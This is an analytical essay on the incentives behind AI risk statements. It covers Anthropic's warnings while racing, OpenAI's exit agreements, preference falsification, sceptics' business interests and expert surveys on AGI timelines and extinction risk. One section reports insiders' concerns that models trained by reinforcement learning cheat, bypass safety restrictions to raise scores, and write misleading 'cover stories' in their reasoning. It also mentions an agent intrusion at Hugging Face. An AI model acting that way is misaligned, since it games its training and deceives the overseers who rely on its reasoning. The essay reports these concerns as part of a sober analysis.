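In January 2026 Amodei criticised some of the people who share his concerns. He warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that disaster is inevitable or quasi-religious thinking about risk, and complained that sensational voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. Someone who wanted as much fear as possible would not say this, but an AI company would probably benefit most from moderate fear, enough to make it look responsible but not enough to get its products banned.

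None of this makes Hubinger's estimate accurate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people take a figure such as 10 percent as a sign of expertise, when nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI or a record of predicting them. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants researchers to describe the dangers without giving numbers. His point about the lack of evidence is fair, but "a serious risk" could mean 1 percent or 50 percent. With Hubinger's figure, people at least know roughly what he believes and can notice if he changes his mind.

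### Warning and racing at once

AI developers who warn that the technology might kill everyone face the question of why they build it. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems and launched xAI the same year. Anthropic has faced the question most directly, because it has made safety central to its reputation.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. CAIS made three more specific charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

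- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety promises, by dropping unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about investors supports Serazio's argument better than anything in the September warnings, because it accuses Anthropic of telling the public that a capability is dangerous while telling shareholders that the same capability is an asset. Both descriptions could be accurate, though. A drug can be both effective and toxic, and its maker would have to tell investors and patients different things about it.

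More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he faults Anthropic for ignoring a correct warning. An accelerationist could instead fault it for giving the warning. Many kinds of people therefore distrust Anthropic, but they don't share a view of the danger. Some signatories also have business interests of their own. Verdon, George Hotz and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin all run technology companies, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face.

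Amodei set out his general defence that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He says a careful company at the front can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. He encourages new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Amodei admits to a "real tension", because leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up everyone else. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

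The defence is coherent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent without Anthropic, and that the company's example lowers it by 3 percentage points while the competition it creates raises it by 1. The risk would then be 10 percent, and Anthropic could warn of it and still be right to keep building. If its example lowered the risk by only 1 point and the competition raised it by 3, the risk would be 14 percent and Anthropic should stop. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei's story about recruits concerns only one of them.

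Warning of catastrophe while racing to build AI doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere, but he could be deceiving himself. The heads of several rival companies could each believe that the world is safer with their own firm in front, and most of them would have to be wrong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The belief that Anthropic should lead also made its founders rich, which is a good reason to ask for better evidence than anecdotes. The February change to its safety policy is similarly ambiguous. A company would drop a promise to pause if it thought pausing alone was useless, but also if it found the promise inconvenient before a share sale.

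### Charities that depend on concern

Safety nonprofits need donors and influence, even though they have no shares to sell. CAIS's announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), appears on a page with a donation button. If the public stopped worrying about extinction, CAIS, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI would struggle to justify their budgets. METR, an evaluation group that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, would gain access and authority if governments adopted his plan.

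A risk estimate can greatly affect a charity's appeal. If a $10 million project would remove one-thousandth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, then doubling the estimate of that risk doubles the number of lives the project can be expected to save per dollar.

- If the risk is 10 percent, the project saves 800,000 lives on average, at $12.50 each.
- If the risk is 0.1 percent, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each.

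The higher estimate makes the project look a hundred times better. But even at $1,250 per life, the project costs less than the several thousand dollars that leading global health charities typically need to save one. A nonprofit whose donors reason this way can therefore appeal to them without claiming that the risk is high. It has more reason to exaggerate how much its project would reduce the risk, which outsiders find even harder to check than the risk itself. Claiming that catastrophe is certain would hurt its fundraising, because donors would see no point in paying to prevent it.

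Organisations would be more tempted to overstate risks if their donors responded more to alarm than to careful estimates. Measuring that temptation would take a study like Hong and Kubik's research on stock analysts, but one that compared how much money cautious and alarming organisations of similar quality raise. A nonprofit that depends on access to AI companies, however, has a reason to soften its criticism of them, and CAIS lost some goodwill at Anthropic by organising the statement.

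### Whom the public believes

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, just after the executives' statements. About half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 26 percent said the leaders meant such statements as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. The gap between the two groups is far larger than the poll's margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

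Respondents knew no more than Serazio does about what the executives believe, so the result is evidence about their credibility, not their honesty. It also presents belief and marketing as alternatives, although a warning can be both sincere and a form of marketing.

The same poll is more useful for judging whether fear helps sell AI. Seventeen percent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Forty-eight percent said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that even among Trump voters, 44 percent favoured a pause and 40 percent favoured continuing. Warnings of extinction may convince investors that AI is powerful, but they apparently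 made many potential customers want a pause.

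## What makes other researchers understate their views or stay silent?

The executives who warned of catastrophe in September 2026 run their companies and needed nobody's permission to speak. Most researchers are in a weaker position. A professor needs other academics to approve her papers and grants, and an engineer may have most of her savings in her employer's shares. Either may find it safer to give a milder forecast than the one she believes, or none at all.

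Silence can mislead the public even when nobody lies. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers think AI could cause human extinction this century. If 30 of them keep quiet and everyone else speaks, a journalist who counts opinions will find that 10 of 70 researchers, or 14 percent, hold that view.

### Ridicule and peer review

Failed promises embarrassed AI researchers in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, which gave their successors a reason to avoid talking about human-level machines. Talking about extinction was even riskier. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares the attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

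Peer review can make that suspicion hurt a paper's chances of publication, because the researchers who judge the paper may object to a forecast that none of its experiments support. Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of papers, and a paragraph about extinction would lower a paper's chances to 22 percent. The paragraph adds nothing to the author's results, so she cuts it, whatever she believes. If most authors do the same, students who read the published papers will think that hardly anyone in the field is worried. Krueger and Saphra describe attitudes rather than rejected papers, so their accounts don't show how often reviewers penalize such forecasts.

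Some academic caution has nothing to do with fear. A scientist who declines to name a date for AGI may simply not have one.

Ridicule does less harm to famous people. The physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark published an early warning about AI in April 2014 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had co-written the field's standard textbook. A doctoral student who signed the same article would have risked much more, just as inexperienced stock analysts risk more than experienced ones when they make bold forecasts.

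The stigma has since weakened. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" that has no trouble attracting students. In some departments a student may therefore gain by sounding worried, and someone who doubts the danger may keep quiet after joining a safety group. But people who fear extinction still face mockery. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, tech workers turned the format of his post into a joke. Yann LeCun attributed such fears to "paranoia" in an interview for Forlini's (2026) *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

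Worried researchers may add to the problem by sounding ashamed of their fears. According to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, listeners are more likely to treat a fear as shameful if the speaker does, and they take it more seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious threat. The evidence is anecdotal and includes a dinner with an elected official. Speaking this way may well work, since audiences tend to reward confidence, but that also gives people who are only 10 percent sure of a disaster a reason to sound much surer.

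### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. Employees usually think of vested shares as money they have already earned. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been using vested shares to stop former employees from criticising it.

1. OpenAI sent the leaver a termination letter. To keep her vested shares, she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days, and in at least two cases the paperwork expired after seven.
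2. By signing, she promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life. She couldn't even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the Vox passage that Willison quotes.
3. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke her promise, she could lose all her vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.
4. When one leaver refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so he might have had to wait years to turn his shares into money.

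Most employees who left OpenAI gave in and signed the agreement. It didn't mention forecasts, but a risk estimate is hard to separate from criticism. Anyone who says that OpenAI's next model has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster is also implying that OpenAI is reckless.

Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a threat can deter criticism without being carried out. If a departing employee has $2 million in vested shares and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them if she criticises the company, her expected loss from speaking out is $200,000.

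Altman also said he hadn't known about the provision, but his signature, dated April 2023, was on the incorporation documents that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares. He may have signed without studying them. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The declaration is one man's account, although sworn testimony carries legal risks that a social media post doesn't.

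OpenAI withdrew most of the terms within a week of the first report. The table combines Vox's reporting with the company's message to former staff, which Bloomberg described in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

| Subject | Under the exit papers | After the reversal of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | At risk unless the leaver signed | Safe whether or not the leaver signed |
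| Criticism of OpenAI | Forbidden for life | Allowed, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other |
| Company share sales | OpenAI could exclude the leaver | OpenAI expected to keep including leavers but made no binding promise |
| Confidential information | Secret | Still secret |

Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few of the hundreds of former employees who had been under the ban had publicly confirmed their release. It borrowed an idea from internet companies, some of which posted a notice that they had never received a secret order for customers' data and could delete it if one arrived. If former employees likewise announced that they were free to criticise OpenAI, silence would be evidence that someone was still under the ban. For example, if half of former employees were still under the ban and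 60 percent of the others announced that they were free, a former employee who said nothing would have a 71 percent chance of being under it.

### What changed after 2024

In June 2024 another group of OpenAI insiders complained publicly about the agreements, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounted. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign when he left. The group pointed out in an open letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but that a company can build a dangerous AI system without breaking any law.

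Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements, as co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said the company was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills the gap the letter described. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Developers of the most advanced models can't use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to a manager who can act on the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report internally. But the act doesn't protect other employees, and it doesn't cover public statements, such as a risk estimate given on a podcast.

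Shares can also discourage people from speaking, even when no contract forbids it. Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His choice is good evidence of sincerity, but a colleague with the same fears could have waited two months and begun to receive shares. Colleagues who stay may also resent a public warning. David Sacks responded to Coxon's post by calling for a pause in Anthropic's share offering, which would have delayed a windfall for many of Coxon's former colleagues.

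### Doubts about unreleased models

Some employees will tell a reporter anonymously what they won't say under their own names. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

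The sources gave two technical reasons for concern:

- Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for passing tests, also makes them better at cheating. A model may bypass a safety restriction if doing so raises its score.
- Researchers check models partly by reading the step-by-step reasoning that the models write out. The most advanced internal models sometimes leave their reasoning out or write a misleading "cover story", so the check is becoming less reliable.

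Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security and might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson disputed that employees have these doubts.

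It is harder to tell how many employees have these fears. Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, and frightened employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Anonymity protects sources from their employers, but it also means nobody can hold them to their statements later. A claim that a model is too powerful to release might also make the company that built it look good. But the report appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors would be unlikely to welcome news that its best models might never go on sale.

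### How a hidden opinion can surface

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. His theory explains how a view that many people hold can seem rare and then suddenly seem widespread. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) applies it to the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, which surprised even very well-informed people. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, publicly predicted victory, but a few months before it came he told close associates that the Shah would survive.

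In Kuran's model, people weigh reputation and integrity when they decide what to say. Their reputation improves with the number of others who openly take the same side, while their integrity suffers more the further their words are from their beliefs. They ignore how their words might affect the outcome, since one person among millions has almost no effect on it.

In a hypothetical example of the model, ten researchers all privately think their company is moving too fast. The first to say so would face a penalty of 10 points in lost friends and prospects, and the penalty falls by one point for each colleague who has already spoken. The discomfort of staying silent is 9.5 points for the two most troubled researchers, then 8.5, 7.5 and so on down to 1.5 for the least troubled. Nobody speaks, because even the most troubled researchers feel less discomfort than the penalty for speaking first.

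Then a minor incident raises one researcher's discomfort to 10.5. She speaks, which lowers the penalty to 9, so the researcher at 9.5 speaks too. The penalty falls to 8, below the third researcher's 8.5, and this continues until all ten have spoken. If the third researcher's discomfort had been 7.5, only two would have spoken. An outsider would have seen silence in both companies beforehand and couldn't have predicted in which one all ten would speak.

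Kuran wrote about political preferences, but the same pressures can make people misreport their beliefs. He later applied the theory in *Now out of Never* to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments, arguing that people who hid their opposition had misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

### Lost fear or new evidence?

Some events of September 2026 fit Kuran's theory. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Within hours Samuel Marks, a senior researcher at Anthropic, joined Evan Hubinger in supporting him and wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI and several company heads made their own statements within days.

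But the opinion was already public. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton had signed a public statement in May 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, roughly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow automated AI development. September was different partly because more people were paying attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the panic to millions of people learning that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

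Researchers also had new reasons to worry, including the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Christiano attributed his warning to recent progress. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) adds that the companies work with new models weeks before the public does and have early training data on future ones months in advance, so their staff may be reacting to progress that outsiders can't see.

Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, was unconvinced by Coxon's post and told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either company's practices. This is a fair criticism of the post as evidence, but Coxon may have seen something new and been unable to share it because it was confidential.

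The two explanations imply different things about private opinion. If people had only been hiding their fears, they should have sounded about as worried in private in January as in August, whereas new evidence should have made them more worried over time. Axios had spoken with dozens of company insiders over several months and found them "increasingly spooked", which favours the new-evidence explanation. But months of accumulating evidence don't explain why so many people spoke within five days. Kuran's theory is more useful here, because Hubinger's example may have made it safer for others to follow.

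Kuran also gives a reason to be wary of what people say after a revolution succeeds. It is then prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and many people claim to have lost faith in the old order earlier than they did. A researcher who says after September 2026 that she had been afraid for years may be doing the same. Dated statements, such as the paper on AI safety that Amodei and Christiano published in 2016, are better evidence. Someone who first spoke up on 10 September has no such record of earlier concern.

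### Doubters with something to sell

Sceptics can have as much at stake as enthusiasts, and LeCun is the clearest case. After leaving Meta, he started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Less than three months after its founding, AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

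LeCun's public statements since then have suited his company's interests. In June 2026 he warned that AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). In July he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). If language models led to AGI in the next few years, investors would have much less reason to pay for an alternative.

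LeCun already doubted language models when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He probably founded AMI because he held that view, rather than adopting the view to promote AMI. But he would have much more to lose by changing his mind now that AMI is a $3.5 billion company.

LeCun separately told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and that the warnings are bad for the industry he works in. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, and Melanie Mitchell's points about OpenAI's security support that explanation. He also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which contradicts Amodei's account of the attack. Records of the intrusion could settle that disagreement, regardless of which man has more to gain.

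Listeners can account for a speaker's interests only if they know about them. Dina (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* that a new venture capital firm named LeCun as a partner in July and collapsed within eight hours over undisclosed "exclusive relationships". The episode shows how quickly a commentator's financial ties can change, though it doesn't show that LeCun concealed anything.

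Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" in September 2026 and repeated his earlier charge that the industry stokes fear for its own benefit. Constantin's outlet looked into the recent wave of posts and found that people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. In 2023, Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is over a million times higher and covers only a decade. The objection that nobody has the data to support Hubinger's estimate also applies to Ng's, since being so confident that a disaster won't happen takes just as much knowledge.

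Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who writes books and a newsletter critical of the industry, said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans, but he considers cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks. This position is harder to explain by self-interest, because a critic who wanted only to dismiss AI would have no reason to concede that it could do so much damage.

Government officials can also have a stake. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, described the reaction to Coxon's post as a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere.

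Chipmakers and investors lose money if fear of AI leads to limits on training. Nvidia has invested in both AMI and OpenAI, so it can profit whether or not LeCun is right about language models, as long as both companies keep buying chips. Its investment in AMI is therefore weak evidence for his views. Nvidia would profit most if people believed that AI will soon be extremely powerful but is safe enough to leave unregulated.

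## Do anonymous surveys differ from public statements?

Researchers who stay quiet at work or exaggerate on podcasts may answer more frankly in anonymous surveys. In large surveys, AI researchers give later dates for human-level machines than company heads give in public. Their typical risk estimate is lower than the starkest public warnings and far higher than the firmest reassurances. But most survey respondents are not the people who make headlines, so the difference can't show how many public speakers misstate their beliefs.

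### What 2,778 AI authors expected in 2023

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts wanted to avoid attracting people who were especially worried. It also paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 15 percent of those invited, or 2,778 people, took part.

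In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked survey respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

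They asked another group when machines would be able to take over every occupation. That average didn't reach 50 percent until 2116.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with median answers of 5 or 10 percent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

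Concern was therefore common among published AI researchers three years before the warnings of September 2026. But 55 percent of those asked also said that people's worries about future AI are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A journalist could cite the same survey as evidence that researchers are alarmed about AI or that they are dismissive of public concern.

Respondents may not have known how much they disagreed with each other. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that only 10 percent thought they differed "a lot" from the typical researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, but individual forecasts varied widely. Someone who shifts a public forecast toward the consensus may therefore be wrong that there is one.

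People still usually cite the 2023 figures. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

### LEAP and the safety leaders

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) and the general public. The institute publishes group medians and quotes panelists' written reasons without naming them. It surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts draws a new list of authors for each round.

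In 2025, most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' predictions. For example, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted overall unemployment of at least 10 to 20 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Other comparisons are less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey wave from late 2025 that asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by the end of 2032. The institute compared this with Sam Altman's prediction of "ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon". Altman's companies could have twice the staff and a tenth of the value, so his prediction could come true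 years before the event in the survey.

The institute asked about AGI itself between 20 April and 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, a system had to meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
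- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave a median probability of 80 percent that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming this would happen, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Newspapers could easily leave out that assumption. An expert who holds both median views, an 80 percent chance that the assumption holds and a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 if it does, gives AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050. The experts' 75 percent point is 2065, so her overall chance would pass 50 percent in about 2057.

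People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. The median respondent saw a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy by 2033. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The organisers invited people who already took these dangers seriously, so high estimates are unsurprising.

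### Surveys and public forecasts side by side

The table compares survey medians with statements by people at AI companies. For ESPAI, the year is when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

| Date | Who | Event | Timeline | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI authors (ESPAI) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 5 percent, with no deadline |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | Probably 3 to 5 years | None given |
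| January 2026 | Dario Amodei | "Powerful AI" | As little as 1 to 2 years, possibly much longer | None given |
| February 2026 | Safety leaders | AI can automate over 90 percent of roles | 2033 | 25 percent by 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Not part of the AGI question |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 | Not part of the AGI question |
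| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10 percent |
| October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2 to 3 years | None given |

Company heads give the earliest dates, followed by safety leaders and then the broad panels. Hassabis's date is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' date.

Amodei's row makes the gap look wider than it is, because "1 to 2 years" is only the near end of his range. On the average ESPAI curve, HLMI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. Someone with that forecast could have said in 2023 both that machines might outdo people at everything within four years and that 2047 was the best single guess.

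Risk estimates don't follow the same order. Hubinger, who works at a company, gave a higher risk estimate for one decade than the median AI author gave for all time, but Andrew Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is 500,000 times lower than the ESPAI median.

### How wording moves the answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its substance. These effects can be as large as the differences between groups in the table.

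ESPAI's respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but the wording and order of the questions may be part of the reason. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after several others about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how hard some work is to automate. Some respondents may also have thought that the two events were different.

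Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance, and the rest for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50 percent point was 2040 with the first method and 2057 with the second. Safety leaders' median date is 14 years earlier than ESPAI's, a smaller difference than the 17 years between these two reasonable ways of asking about the same event.

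Analysts also have to choose which result to announce. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of responses and combining the answers about tasks and jobs, and rates both changes as having a high impact on how people understand the survey. An executive who wants an early date can quote the survey's 2047 result, and a sceptic can quote its 2116 result.

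Estimates of very small risks can be even less stable. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 percent. When the researchers asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that the first answer is 750,000 times the second. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway. ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, whereas one would expect lower ones if 5 percent were a careless way of saying "almost never".

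### Different people, different years

Differences in definition can't fully explain why LEAP's date is three years later than ESPAI's. LEAP's AGI question leaves out physical work, which ESPAI's HLMI includes, and LEAP panelists had seen two and a half more years of progress. Both should have made LEAP's date earlier. Part of the reason it was later may be that LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has, and panels can be slow to agree. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may doubt that progress in the laboratory will continue at the same pace.

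Survey answers also depend on who responds. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median HLMI date of 2030 among a group of forecasters, though it defines HLMI as AI better than people at every cognitive task. People who follow AI closely enough to enter a forecasting exercise about it probably expect more from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters with short and long timelines did about equally well on questions about 2025, so the group's expectations aren't obviously wrong.

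Expectations can also change quickly. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after ChatGPT appeared. Hassabis made his statement in October 2026, three years after the 2023 survey, and some ESPAI respondents may have adopted his view since then.

LEAP can track the same people over time, and their answers changed less. The institute asks panelists to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

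Opinions about policy may have shifted further. In 2023, 35 percent of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions differ, so the increase could be smaller or larger than it looks.

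Survey answers aren't independent of public statements, because respondents read the news. Suppose an economist would predict AGI in 2050 from her own evidence, but gives a quarter of the weight to company heads who say 2028, because they have seen unreleased models. Her survey answer is then 2044.5. This is sensible if the company heads are right, but if they are exaggerating, she has unknowingly passed on part of their exaggeration, and the survey understates the gap between executives and everyone else.

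### The 85 percent who didn't answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

A survey with a low response rate can be far off if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose 15 percent of those invited answer, and 40 percent of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. If only 20 percent of the others would have done the same, the true share among everyone invited would be 23 percent.

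AI Impacts replies that a response rate of 15 percent is normal for a survey with so many invitations. It also points out that 95 percent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few quit because of the questions about extinction. And among respondents who had given little or no previous thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the risk was still 5 percent.

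That last result is good evidence that alarmed people didn't produce the 5 percent figure by responding at a higher rate. It is weaker evidence about dismissive people who chose not to respond. AI Impacts knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10 percent of those who didn't respond, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely.

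Even that many non-respondents wouldn't change the median. If all of them had answered zero, 8.5 percent of the people invited would be added as zeros. If the other non-respondents resembled those who answered, the new median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the existing answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was 5 percent, the same as the median, because so many people gave that figure. However, the mean would fall, as would the share of people who gave 10 percent or more.

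The biases from measured differences in response rates partly cancel out. Women were about a third less likely to respond than average and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave higher estimates of risk.

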